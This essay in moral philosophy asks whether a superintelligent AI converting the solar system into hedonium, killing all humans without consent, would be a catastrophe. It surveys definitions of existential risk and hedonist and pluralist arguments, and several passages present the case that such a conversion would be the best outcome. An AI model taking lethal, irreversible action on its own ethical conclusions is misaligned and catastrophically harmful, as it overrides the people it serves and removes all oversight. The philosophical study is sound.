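# Would it be a catastrophe if a superintelligent AI turned the solar system into hedonium?

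## Hedonium, the scenario, and what counts as a catastrophe

Hedonium is hypothetical matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible for the energy it uses. Nobody knows how to make it. Moral philosophers and forum writers discuss it because it isolates a question about value unusually well. Suppose that a superintelligent AI, one far better than humans at practically every kind of thinking, rebuilt the solar system as hedonium, and that humanity died out in the process. Some people would welcome the result and others would call it about the worst thing that could happen, though both may agree on every physical detail. They disagree about what is good and, to a surprising extent, about what the word "catastrophe" means.

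### The word and its relatives

The name "hedonium" comes from a blog post by the researcher Carl Shulman, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012). The post addresses readers who add up everyone's pleasure, subtract everyone's pain, and want to know the total if humanity spreads into space. Shulman observed that the Sun's output exceeds the energy that goes into life on Earth by several orders of magnitude, and the part that powers animal nervous systems by even more. Efficient hardware could emulate those nervous systems using far less energy than bodies do. An engineer could also streamline a conscious program until it had just the features that yield pleasure, and run it on "computronium", Shulman's word for mature computing hardware. He used "hedonium" for computronium optimised to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for its painful counterpart.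 He reckoned that if a civilisation used a nontrivial part of a galaxy's resources for either, human and animal life on Earth would be negligible in the total.

In that post, Shulman had in mind civilisations that set aside part of what they own for hedonium, or individuals whose personal hedonism leads them to turn themselves, or copies of themselves, into it. His scenarios do not involve an AI killing anyone. Shulman also left open how much of a mind hedonium would have. If pleasure requires conscious reflection, or some connection to memory and decision, then hedonium must include these. The entry on the forum LessWrong defines hedonium more narrowly, as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness in a constant state of supreme bliss, and gives "orgasmium" as another name. The difference matters because an objection to blissful stupor may not apply to a mind that reflects and remembers.

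"Utilitronium" is the broader term. AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* defines it as relatively homogeneous matter optimised for maximum utility, so for an AI that values only paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. The entry adds that no homogeneous arrangement would be best for more complex values. A "utilitronium shockwave" is the conversion of all matter in the universe into utilitronium as quickly as possible, in a front that moves outward at nearly the speed of light. EA Forum's *Hedonium*, which credits the term to Shulman, notes that some writers use "utilitronium" to mean hedonium, while others reserve it for whatever a given theory treats as the bearer of value, such as satisfied preferences. A recent paper from the research organisation Forethought, *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), introduces "valorium" for the good, if there is one, that yields the most moral value per unit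 of resources, which would be hedonium if hedonism is true.

### The central case

In this scenario, an AI permanently converts the solar system into hedonium, killing every human and every other animal without anyone's consent. The hedonium is assumed to feel intense pleasure, which favours its defenders and which a sceptic about machine feeling would reject. The conversion is also assumed to have no effect on what happens to other stars, and this assumption will matter later.

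An AI might turn the solar system into hedonium because its makers wanted it to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom covers this possibility in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he imagines a small group that controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. The makers might instead have carelessly given the AI the goal "maximise happiness", in which case, according to LessWrong, it might tile the universe with hedonium, filling it with copies of one optimised structure. Or the AI might reason about ethics for itself and conclude that morality requires the conversion.

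Bostrom also described a machine that does nearly the same thing for no good purpose. People ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Hardly anyone would dispute that this is a disaster. Turning the solar system into hedonium would involve the same deaths, lack of consent and loss of the planets, so it must be more controversial because of what the matter is turned into.

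How much hedonium could be worth depends on what is good in itself. *Hedonism* is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. For a hedonist, a friendship is valuable only because of the enjoyment it brings or the misery it prevents. *Pluralism* about value is the view that several things are good in themselves. A pluralist can count a mathematician's understanding of a deep theorem as good even if the mathematician takes no pleasure in it.

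An *axiology* is a theory of which outcomes are better than which. It does not by itself determine what anyone should do. Someone may think it better that five patients live and one dies than the reverse, and still hold that a surgeon must not kill the one to give the five his organs. The *total view* is an axiology for populations on which the goodness of an outcome, so far as welfare goes, is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives. On this view, an outcome with twice as many people, all equally happy, is twice as good.

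Hedonism and the total view are independent. A pluralist can add up knowledge and friendship across a population, and a hedonist can deny that creating new happy beings makes the world better. Hedonism and the total view, combined with the claim that the right act is the one with the best outcome, make total hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory most favorable to hedonium. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, point to a symmetry in this kind of classical utilitarianism, under which 10^20 happy lives may be exactly as good as 10^20 miserable ones are bad.

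### Rival definitions of catastrophe

The simplest standard is human extinction. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, adopted it for their survey of technical research because it is relatively concrete and because people broadly agree that it matters. By this standard the central case is a catastrophe by definition, since every human being is dead, and it would still be one if the AI had left bare rock instead of hedonium. The broad agreement behind the standard is also missing here, because some people think this extinction would be justified.

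The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives reasons not to define existential catastrophe as the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. If humans evolved into what biologists would classify as a different species, that alone would be no cause for concern. The same goes, from an impartial point of view, for replacement by artificial beings, provided they have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. She therefore amends the standard to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

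The amended wording fits the hedonium case awkwardly because it leaves unclear whether a single being must be both intelligent and able to feel. The AI may feel nothing, and the hedonium, though it feels a great deal, may not be intelligent. Greaves adds in a footnote that takeover by a non-sentient AI, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of "high-welfare entities of some other kind". This is very nearly the central case, but whether hedonium is "high-welfare" is contested. The hedonist will say that nothing could have higher welfare, and a pluralist may reply that a thing without knowledge, love or projects has little welfare however good it feels.

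Other definitions based on disappearance are equally open to interpretation. The simple version in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) is an event that ends the existence of our descendants, and one can argue either way about whether hedonium made by a machine descends from us. Sotala and Gloor use "value extinction" for a future in which some form of humanity may survive but an AI rules by values that all present-day humans would consider worthless. Read literally, this definition excludes hedonium, because some present-day humans are hedonists. Whether hedonium counts as a catastrophe should not depend on a few dissenters, any more than it should depend on a species boundary.

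Most writers on the subject no longer focus only on extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that *Homo sapiens* might survive under an indifferent AI, as giant pandas survive under human beings, in a future of almost no value. Bostrom, who introduced the concept of existential risk, allowed for this from the start. In 2002 he defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he had specified that he meant its potential "for desirable future development".

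The superintelligence itself plausibly counts as Earth-originating intelligent life. If it does, such life survives in a new form, and whether the scenario is a catastrophe depends on the word "desirable". Bostrom uses the term "shrieks" for disasters in which some posthuman civilisation comes about but occupies an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. He conceded that we cannot tell which scenarios are shrieks unless we know what is desirable. Hedonium certainly occupies a narrow band of what is possible, but a hedonist will deny that it occupies a narrow band of what is desirable. Even the clause about annihilation depends on a value judgment. Bostrom remarked that if it really were better not to exist, the voluntary end of the species would be no existential disaster, and he acknowledged that his definition rests on the unstated assumption that it is not better.

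The philosopher Toby Ord, in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In a passage quoted in the forum post *are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord explains that the focus on humanity is not supposed to exclude the value of the environment or of other animals, though his definition sounds more partial to human beings than Bostrom's. Greaves treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent. Whether hedonium counts as a catastrophe under Ord's definition depends on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the hedonist can say that the AI fulfilled the solar system's potential, and the pluralist can say that the AI destroyed it.

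Greaves rejects that reading for reasons unconnected with hedonism. Hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since even an extinct humanity might reappear through some extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation. And the best future would still be possible under a world dictatorship with a one per cent chance of overthrow, so the dictatorship would not count as an existential catastrophe, although it is just the kind of outcome people fear. She concludes that claims about potential, properly understood, are claims about expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities.

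Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They call the opposite, an event after which there is much more expected value than before, an "existential eucatastrophe". Their definition explicitly depends on a theory of value. Turning the solar system into hedonium would therefore be a catastrophe on one theory and a eucatastrophe on another. They use "value" to mean whatever we care about and want in the world. If that means what people now alive actually want, hedonium presumably does badly, because few of them want to die for it. If it means what people ought to care about, hedonists can still argue that the conversion would be good.

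The definition that Greaves herself prefers is the most exact. An event qualifies if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value, and she measures the fraction against a scenario in which humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Let F be the expected value of the future as things stood before the event, C the expected value given the event, and X the expected value given painless extinction. The event is a catastrophe if

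F − C > α(F − X),

where α stands for "a large fraction". Greaves suggests 90 per cent and says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

Hedonium makes this inequality easier to interpret than most events do, because humanity goes extinct in it anyway. The event consists of an extinction plus a product. Rearranging the terms gives

C − X < (1 − α)(F − X).

The left side is the value of the hedonium minus any extra badness from the way people die, compared with painless extinction. The right side is a share of the value humanity's future would have had. With α at 50 per cent, hedonium is not an existential catastrophe if it is worth at least half as much as the future it replaced. With α at 90 per cent, it need only be worth a tenth as much. In an example with invented figures, humanity's future is worth 100. A hedonist who values the hedonium at a million will call the event a eucatastrophe,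 and someone who thinks the hedonium is worthless will call it a catastrophe at either value of α. For a moderate pluralist who values the hedonium at 30, the event is an existential catastrophe with α at 50 per cent but not with α at 90 per cent, even though by her own figures 70 per cent of the value has been lost.

The definition assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, as Greaves says. Some people disagree because they give strong priority to reducing suffering, or because they think the harm humans do to animals outweighs the good in human lives. Others hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, so it is unclear what is lost when future people never come to exist. If F − X is negative, the inequality can count improvements as catastrophes. For example, if F − X is −10 and α is one half, an event that raised expected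 value by 2 would qualify. Greaves recommends a different benchmark for people with such views but leaves open what it should be.

### Four questions inside one word

The value-based definitions all concern the outcome, but people who call the hedonium scenario a catastrophe often mean something else as well. They may mean that the outcome is bad, that the act was wrong, or that what happened was bad for us. When they say that something was lost, they are comparing the outcome with something else, usually without saying what.

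An event is wrong only if an agent is responsible for it. An asteroid that killed everyone would be terrible, but no one would have done wrong. In the hedonium case, whether anyone did wrong may depend on how the AI came to convert the solar system. If its makers wanted the conversion, they planned the death of everyone alive. If they worded an instruction badly, they were reckless with other people's lives. If the AI reasoned its way to the conversion, it is also unclear whether a machine can be to blame. The outcome is the same in each case, so someone can consistently believe that it is excellent and that bringing it about was monstrous. The surgeon's critic similarly believes that it is good for the five patients to live but wrong to save them that way.

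Whether it would be bad for us is a separate question. Everyone alive at the time would lose the rest of their life, and the pleasure would go to something else. An impartial axiology counts that loss as one of a great many gains and losses, but on a person-affecting view it may be most of what matters. Bostrom touched on this when he noted that a large part of what makes a posthuman world desirable might be that it contains as many as possible of the people now alive. On that assumption, without a breakthrough in life extension or the widespread use of cryonics, even a smooth transition to a flourishing posthuman world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly everyone alive today would have died before it came. He called the assumption "loaded with a profound axiological problem" and did not try to resolve it.

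Whether hedonium counts as a gain or a loss depends on the *baseline*, the future it is compared with. People who share all their values can still disagree because they have different baselines in mind. One possible baseline is today's world continuing much as it is, with its poverty and factory farms. Another is the best future humanity could build. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a modest version called "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live much as they like, while science advances, peace has replaced war, and there is minimal suffering among animals and non-biological beings. These two baselines are so far apart in value that hedonium could be much better than the first and still worse than the second.

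The definitions also use different baselines. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares outcomes with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve something wonderful is itself a catastrophe. Their own definition compares expected value before and after the event. This third baseline is an average over good and bad futures, so it depends on how good one thinks humanity's chances are.

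Suppose a pluralist values the continuation of today's world at 1, a solar system of hedonium at 50 and the utopia at 1,000 (these figures are also invented). Hedonium is then fifty times as valuable as today's world but has only 5 per cent of the utopia's value. If humanity has a ten per cent chance of reaching the utopia and otherwise carries on as now, the expected value of its future is about 101, so choosing hedonium would give up about half of that value. If the chance is only one per cent, the expected value is about 11, and the same pluralist should see hedonium as an improvement. A pluralist who is pessimistic enough about humanity's prospects can therefore reach the hedonist's verdict without accepting hedonism.

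The stipulation about other stars also concerns the baseline. *Beyond Existential Risk* puts the number of accessible star systems at roughly 10^22. Without the stipulation, the AI might convert the solar system and then stop, whereas a surviving humanity might have had one chance in 10^20 of filling all of those systems with hedonium. If the systems are roughly alike, that chance has the expected value of a hundred solar systems of hedonium, so a consistent total hedonist who goes by expected value would have to count the conversion as a catastrophe too. To bring out the disagreement about what is good, the comparison has to be between the solar system as hedonium and the solar system as humanity would otherwise have used it.

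## The hedonist case that it would be the best outcome

On that comparison, a hedonist can argue from four premises that hedonium would be the best thing that could happen to the solar system:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. Amounts of pleasure and pain add up across subjects, and an outcome is better the larger the balance of pleasure.
3. It makes no difference who or what feels a pleasure.
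4. A joule of energy yields more pleasure in hedonium than in human lives.

The solar system has a limited amount of energy. If the premises are true, every joule that sustains a human being could have done more good in hedonium, and in the best future for the solar system no energy goes to human beings. This assumes that the harm done in getting there, including some eight billion deaths, is small compared with the gain.

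Premise 4 is nearly true by definition. If hedonium is whatever yields the most pleasure per unit of energy, as Shulman defined it, then human lives cannot yield more. At most they could yield as much, in which case a solar system full of people would already be hedonium. How much less they would yield is an open question. The other three premises are claims about value and need a different kind of argument.

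### Why only pleasure would count

Peter Singer, the philosopher best known for his work on animals and global poverty, long held that a person's life goes well when certain of their preferences are satisfied. Roger Crisp writes in *Is pleasure all that matters?* (Oxford University Press) that the work of Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century Cambridge philosopher, helped turn Singer into a hedonist. The change bears on hedonium, since a hedonist cannot say, as Singer once could, that killing a person is especially bad because it leaves a preference to go on living unfulfilled.

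Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later defended Sidgwick's utilitarianism in *The Point of View of the Universe*. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, they conclude that reason requires us to maximise the amount of feeling in the world that those who have it consider desirable. By that measure, few outcomes, if any, would be better than a solar system of hedonium.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) defend premise 1 by appealing to reflection. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, a reply to critics of the book, they explain that Sidgwick asks us to think about what is ultimately desirable and expects us to agree that only conscious experiences have intrinsic value. They infer that if insects, pigs or people with profound brain damage feel pleasure, their experiences have intrinsic value, but if they feel nothing, their existence has none. By the same reasoning,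 hedonium's experiences would have intrinsic value if it felt pleasure, even if it were not human or clever and had no life story.

Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that intelligent beings at least implicitly apprehend as desirable when they experience it, so hedonium might be too simple to have pleasure in this sense. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply by comparing the word "pleasure" to "poisonous". A mushroom is poisonous if it would make people ill when eaten, even if nobody ever eats it. Likewise, a feeling can be pleasure in a creature that can't judge it desirable, as long as an intelligent being who had that feeling would judge it so.

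Appeals to reflection persuade only people who reach the same answer when they reflect. The philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette (2023), in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, tries to avoid this problem by arguing that we observe the goodness of pleasure directly. On Rawlette's view, a scientist listing all the qualities found in conscious experience would include colours, sounds and smells, along with two qualities that she could describe only as "good" and "bad". The scientist would then have found value itself among the facts. Rawlette holds that to be intrinsically good is just to have that felt quality of goodness, and that a being that never felt pleasure or pain would have desires but no idea of what could justify them.

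The standard reply comes from G. E. Moore, who held that whatever descriptive property one names, it remains an open question whether that property is good. Rawlette grants that people can sensibly say that not everything pleasant is good. She explains this by the several meanings of "good", since a pleasure may have terrible effects or come from a cruel disposition. But she thinks nobody can sensibly say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. If someone insisted on this, we would wonder whether they meant the same feeling. This is not enough to support her view, because someone may agree that pleasure is good in some way and still doubt that "pleasant" and "intrinsically good" mean the same thing.

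Another objection is that pain is bad only because we dislike it. Rawlette points to patients who, on morphine or after certain brain operations, still feel the sensation of an injury but no longer feel it as bad. She argues that they have lost a felt quality that is more than a disposition to avoid the sensation. She also cites the surgeon Paul Brand, who made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people who could not feel pain in their hands and feet because of leprosy. The sensors signalled when the patients were injuring themselves, but they carried on anyway. When Brand's team made the signal hurt a part of the body that could still feel, the patients preferred to switch it off. So felt badness motivates people in a way that neutral information does not. Showing that moral badness consists in felt badness would take a further argument.

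All this concerns whether pleasure is good, but premise 1 needs it to be the *only* good. In 80,000 Hours' *Sharon Hewitt Rawlette on why pleasure and pain are the only things that intrinsically matter*, Rawlette defends this stronger claim by asking how we could know about any other good. If fairness had intrinsic value, but that value had no connection to our belief in it, the belief could be true only by an extraordinary coincidence. Pleasure avoids this problem because the good thing is itself the experience. *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, a critical essay, also presents this "distinctive sort of epistemic access" as the view's starting point. But at most the argument shows that pleasure is the only intrinsic good we can be sure of. Rawlette partly concedes this in the interview. She feels strongly drawn to the idea that truly caring for another person is valuable beyond the pleasure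 it brings, and allows that this may be possible even though she can't see how.

She holds that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically as good as an equal pleasure taken in nursing an injured bird, because a pleasure's quality does not depend on how it came about. She thinks the torturer's disposition is dreadful because of what it does to others. If she is right, the deaths that made way for the hedonium are an enormous loss, but they do not make its pleasure any less good.

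### Adding it up, whoever feels it

Premise 2 requires that all pleasures have amounts on a single scale. Rawlette cites the physiologist Michel Cabanac, whose subjects rated various bodily and mental pleasures and displeasures on a common scale, then tended to make choices that maximized the sum of their ratings. She also cites the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp for evidence that grief and physical pain share some brain pathways. These findings concern comparisons within one mind or one kind of mind, so they don't show how to compare the pleasure in a person's afternoon with that in a cubic centimetre of hedonium. A hedonist can still say that the comparison has an answer, even if we cannot find it.

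Rawlette gives three grounds for premise 3, the step from one mind to many. The first is about personal identity. She thinks a person is most plausibly a continuity among experiences, desires and beliefs, with no further self that first acts and later gets the results. On this view, nothing about the connection between my Monday and my Friday gives me more reason to care about Friday's pleasure than about yours. If it makes sense to put up with a dull Monday for the sake of a delightful Friday, it makes sense to weigh pleasures across people in the same way. The second ground is that pain feels, to the person in it, like something anyone in a position to help ought to relieve. The third is that the feeling contains no reference to any particular agent, and bears on action only because actions can cause or prevent it, whoever performs them.

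Singer and de Lazari-Radek argue for premise 3 from evolution. We should expect natural selection to produce creatures who care about themselves, their kin and the small groups they cooperate with, perhaps up to 200 individuals, because concern for strangers who can do nothing in return would usually reduce an animal's reproductive success. Evolution can therefore explain our intuitions favouring ourselves and those close to us whether or not those intuitions are true. Universal benevolence has no such explanation, so it is more likely to be something we grasp by reason. Crisp objects that selection would not favour pure egoism either. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that looking after oneself nearly always helps to spread one's genes, while impartial help to strangers seldom does.

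Derek Parfit put a harder case to the two philosophers. After a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live somewhat longer. Parfit thinks you have sufficient reason to save yourself, although the outcome is slightly worse. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that the stranger has even more at stake, so the stranger's reason is stronger from an impartial standpoint. In the hedonium case, the hedonium takes the stranger's place and stands to gain incomparably more than a few extra years. But unlike the stranger, the hedonium does not exist yet. Impartiality among those who exist does not by itself imply that we should create anyone, so that part of the argument depends on premise 2. Singer and de Lazari-Radek also describe their evolutionary argument as persuasive but not decisive.

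Some hedonists say that a person who knowingly picks the sorbet flavour she likes less does something wrong, though only very slightly, because she brings less pleasure into the world and nobody else gains. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that could use its star's light to make hedonium but doesn't does the same kind of wrong on a very large scale.

### What the Sun could power

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts and a human brain runs on about 20, so the Sun's output could power roughly 2 × 10^25 brains. That is some 2 × 10^15 times today's population, before any efficiency gains from better hardware or from leaving out the parts of a mind that do not contribute to pleasure. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reaches a similar figure from computing power. He estimates that a star and a planet-sized structure could support 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain performs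 10^17 or less, which gives at least 10^25 brains per star. The agreement suggests that the order of magnitude does not depend on one set of assumptions, though it is not evidence that anyone could build such a system.

A hedonist can use these figures to weigh the deaths against the happiness hedonium would produce. If each of eight billion people loses forty years, the average Bostrom uses for a sudden extinction, the total loss is about 3 × 10^11 years of life. Hedonium running on the whole output of the Sun would make up that loss in about half a microsecond, even if it were no happier per brain-equivalent than those people would have been. Any terror and pain before death would lengthen the time, but not by enough to matter to a total hedonist.

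Most of the factor of 2 × 10^15 comes from using the whole Sun, whereas humanity now uses a sliver of it. If humanity survived, it might one day use the whole Sun too, which could make hedonium's advantage much smaller. Bostrom's more cautious estimate has about 10^10 biological humans living around an average star, and for a hedonist, hedonium would be at least 10^15 times better than that future. But if people ran happy digital minds on all of the Sun's light, both futures would use the same energy, and hedonium's only advantage would be more pleasure per joule. If hedonium were a hundred times as efficient as those minds, a hedonist should still think that the human future wastes 99 per cent of the Sun's energy. If it were only twice as efficient, the human future would waste half. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth.

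Hedonists can also use the scale of these numbers to explain why their conclusion repels people. Rawlette told 80,000 Hours that a plan to fill the world with machines that feel nothing but pleasure strikes her at first as morally repugnant. She then wondered whether some states of the world might be good even though humans do not like them, and she doubted that anyone's intuitions can register how much value such numbers would involve. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, did not share the repugnance. He said that if he were told a server farm was producing a million times as much pleasure as he had ever felt, he would think that we had won. He added that he finds this easier to think when he pictures a being that can describe its bliss than when he pictures ordinary-looking computers. Neither of them was considering a case in which the server farm had replaced the human race.

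### From electrodes to a shockwave

Philosophers discussed a small version of this case half a century ago. In the 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner found regions of the rat brain where an electric current acted as a reward. Rats with electrodes there learned to press a lever to deliver the current, and some ignored food and pressed every few seconds for hours. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, J. J. C. Smart (1973) imagined a man with electrodes in his skull that produce the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. Smart supposed that the man works by day and stimulates himself in the evening without ill effects, and that technology eventually lets most people spend most of their time that way. He asked whether this society would be the ideal people had been working for, and answered, "Surely the pure hedonist would have to say that it was."

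Smart was at least reluctant to be a pure hedonist. He thought that many people intrinsically prefer complex and intellectual pleasures, and that their disagreement with people who don't reflects an ultimate difference in attitude. He argued that this difference seldom matters in practice, because the higher pleasures are more *fecund*, meaning they lead to further pleasure. Poetry sharpens the mind and mathematics contributes to technology, while someone who presses a switch for pleasure all day produces nothing. He even mentioned that people might lose interest in everything else and the human race might die out.

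A superintelligent AI removes that practical defence. If it repairs the machinery and secures the energy, no one needs mathematicians to keep the pleasure going. Smart joked that if a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, perhaps we should keep only enough humans to look after innumerable millions of placid sheep. The central case replaces the human shepherds with an AI and the sheep with hedonium.

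In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, David Pearce writes that the classical utilitarian "seems ethically committed to converting all accessible matter and energy", including human beings and other animals, into matter optimised for bliss. He notes that hedonistic utilitarianism began as an ethic for legislators, for whom maximum pleasure was never a practical option, so this implication went unnoticed until people could imagine the technology. A strict utilitarian can't dismiss it on the grounds that the technology is centuries away, because the theory gives future pleasure the same weight as present pleasure. Pearce made the same claim in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, collected as *Social Media Pre-2014*.

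Pearce does not share the commitment he reports. He is a negative utilitarian, who puts the relief of suffering first, and on his website, HedWeb, he counts it as an advantage of his own theory that a superintelligence would not be obliged to obliterate a blissful civilisation with a shockwave. Elsewhere on the site, writing about a plan to surround sentient life with hedonium, he put a question mark after the word "mandated". The hedging is reasonable, because the four premises imply that the conversion would be best, but they commit someone to carrying it out only if that person also accepts that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Rawlette accepts that standard, but argues that real agents do better by following general rules, including one against killing the innocent, and setting them aside only when the benefit is overwhelmingly clear.

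Pearce also recognizes that the prospect appeals to almost no one, and suspects this is because people are attached to the self and feel that the bliss would not be *theirs*. He observes that people rarely complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long or that they lose their sense of identity during it, and asks why anyone should want a far greater ecstasy to stop. The comparison is a good answer to someone who finds constant bliss unappealing as an experience, but a weaker one to someone who will be dead when the bliss begins.

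The only open endorsement is in a forum post, *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*. It argues that a hedonium shockwave is the best outcome intelligent life could bring about, not a *reductio ad absurdum* of utilitarianism, and that even a slightly better chance of it outweighs almost any other good one could do. Some readers replied that if the goal is right at all, the way to reach it is the work that people worried about the long-term future already do to keep humanity alive. The post would convert only unthinking matter in solar systems that contain no life, partly as a hedge in case something besides pleasure matters. So even this post implies that the AI should leave our solar system alone, although the four premises give no reason to spare it. Pearce similarly suggests setting aside a region for minds like ours.

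### Where hedonists hesitate

The second premise is the easiest for a hedonist to give up. Smart asked whether one should be indifferent between a universe of one million happy beings and one of two million equally happy beings. He could not help preferring the second, but admitted that he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. A hedonist who feels otherwise may want the highest average happiness instead of the largest total.

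A hedonist who wants the highest average happiness, rather than the highest total, has almost no reason to convert the whole solar system. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 billion people have lived, with lives worth 1 each, and that an AI can make blissful minds worth 100 each. Ten trillion such minds would bring the average over everyone who has ever lived to about 99. At 20 watts each, they would need half a trillionth of the Sun's output, and using the rest could raise the average by at most one more point. But the averaging hedonist has no great reason to keep humanity going either, since people less happy than the hedonium pull the average down. She also has to decide how many subjects a lump of hedonium contains, a question that a hedonist who adds up pleasure can ignore, because the total is the same whether the pleasure belongs to one vast mind or to trillions of small ones.

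Hedonists who add up pleasure across lives have their own objection to an AI that stops at the solar system. Bostrom estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10^13 stars, and that each century's delay in colonising it loses the potential for about 10^38 human lives. He was writing about worthwhile lives in general, and notes that people with richer ideas of welfare should deplore the waste too, but a hedonist can treat the figures as a measure of lost pleasure. On that reading, an AI that turns the solar system into hedonium and prevents anyone from reaching other stars secures only about one ten-trillionth of the pleasure the supercluster could have contained.

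Bostrom argues that even with losses on that scale, safety matters far more than speed to a utilitarian, because galaxies last for billions of years and any delay we could cause would last for years or decades. Cutting the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A hedonist offered a solar system of hedonium tomorrow should therefore refuse it and wait if accepting it meant losing the rest of the universe. Her objection is that the AI would stop there, so if it would go on to the other stars by itself, at least as reliably as humanity would, she no longer needs humanity to reach them.

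In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) questioned what the hedonist should want the AI to make. Self-replicating robots are usually pictured turning each planet they reach into perfect bliss. Trammell argued that each further increase in pleasure takes more resources than the last, so robots maximizing total pleasure would leave each planet well short of perfection and move on, filling the universe with mediocre experiences. The title seems to allude to Parfit's image of an enormous population living on muzak and potatoes.

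In an invented example, bringing a planet to pleasure level 1 takes 1 unit of effort, level 2 takes 4, level 3 takes 9 and level 4 takes 16, so the effort is the square of the level. Reaching each new planet also takes effort. The table shows the total pleasure that 100 units of effort produce when travel takes little effort and when it takes a lot.

| Pleasure on each planet | Cost of producing it | Total if a new planet costs 1 to reach | Total if a new planet costs 9 to reach |
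|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 30 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 16 | 23.5 | 16 |

The robots do best to bring fifty planets to the lowest level when travel takes few resources, but they do best at level 3 when it takes many. The second case matches Trammell's own qualification that if time is limited, expansion through space brings diminishing returns, and the robots should put more effort into the planets they already have.

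The same trade-off can arise in the central case, where the AI never leaves the solar system, with minds in place of planets. The energy needed to run a mind at all, before it feels any pleasure, corresponds to the resources needed to reach a planet. If that energy is small and each increase in the intensity of pleasure takes more energy than the last, the hedonist should want a huge number of mildly contented minds. If running a mind takes a lot of energy, the hedonist should want fewer, happier ones. Nobody knows how much energy minds would need, or whether each increase in intensity would in fact take more than the last. Whichever arrangement yields the most pleasure for the energy would be hedonium by Shulman's definition. The mildly contented minds would not be hedonium by LessWrong's definition, which requires supreme bliss, and they would be far from the endless ecstasy with which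 Pearce makes the prospect attractive.

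## The case that pleasure alone leaves out most of what is good

Pluralists can agree that hedonium would contain more pleasure than every human life put together and still think that a solar system full of it would be a poor place. Their objection is clearest in a case where nobody dies. Suppose an AI arrives at a lifeless solar system much like ours and can either turn it into hedonium or settle it with a happy civilisation that gets less pleasure out of each joule. Nobody loses anything if it chooses hedonium, but a pluralist will still say that most of the good the solar system could have held is missing, because nobody there would understand anything, love anyone or make anything.

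Hedonium that could remember and reflect would have some of the goods that pleasure alone leaves out. Pluralists object to the simpler kind, a region of uniform bliss.

### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes in your brain, convinced that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do certain things as well as feel that we are doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and in his view someone in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. He added that the machine limits us to a reality no deeper than human beings can make.

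Someone in the experience machine at least has the experience of having friends. Hedonium might lack even that, so anyone who thinks the machine leaves out much of a good life should think hedonium leaves out more. But refusing to enter the machine only shows that a person cares about something besides her experiences. People care about many things that do them no good, and a hedonist can say that contact with reality is one of them.

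Most people refuse when researchers put Nozick's question to them, though why they refuse is disputed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* gives refusal rates of 84 per cent in an experiment by the philosopher Dan Weijers and 71 per cent in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven.

In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked 72 American undergraduates whether they would leave an experience machine, rather than whether they would enter one. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door and explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program and that you were never supposed to be in the machine. *A response to experience machine* (2022) quotes the choice you are given, which is to "remain connected to this machine", with your memory of the conversation erased, or "go back to your real life". Of the third of students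 who were told nothing about that real life, 54 per cent chose to leave. Of the third who were told they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison, 13 per cent chose to leave. The rest were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and they split evenly.

If people refused Nozick's offer because they strongly preferred reality, far more than half should have left for Monaco. De Brigard attributes the choices to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer what one already has. People dislike giving up the life they know, whether it is real or simulated. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) repeats this explanation and adds that people avoid risk.

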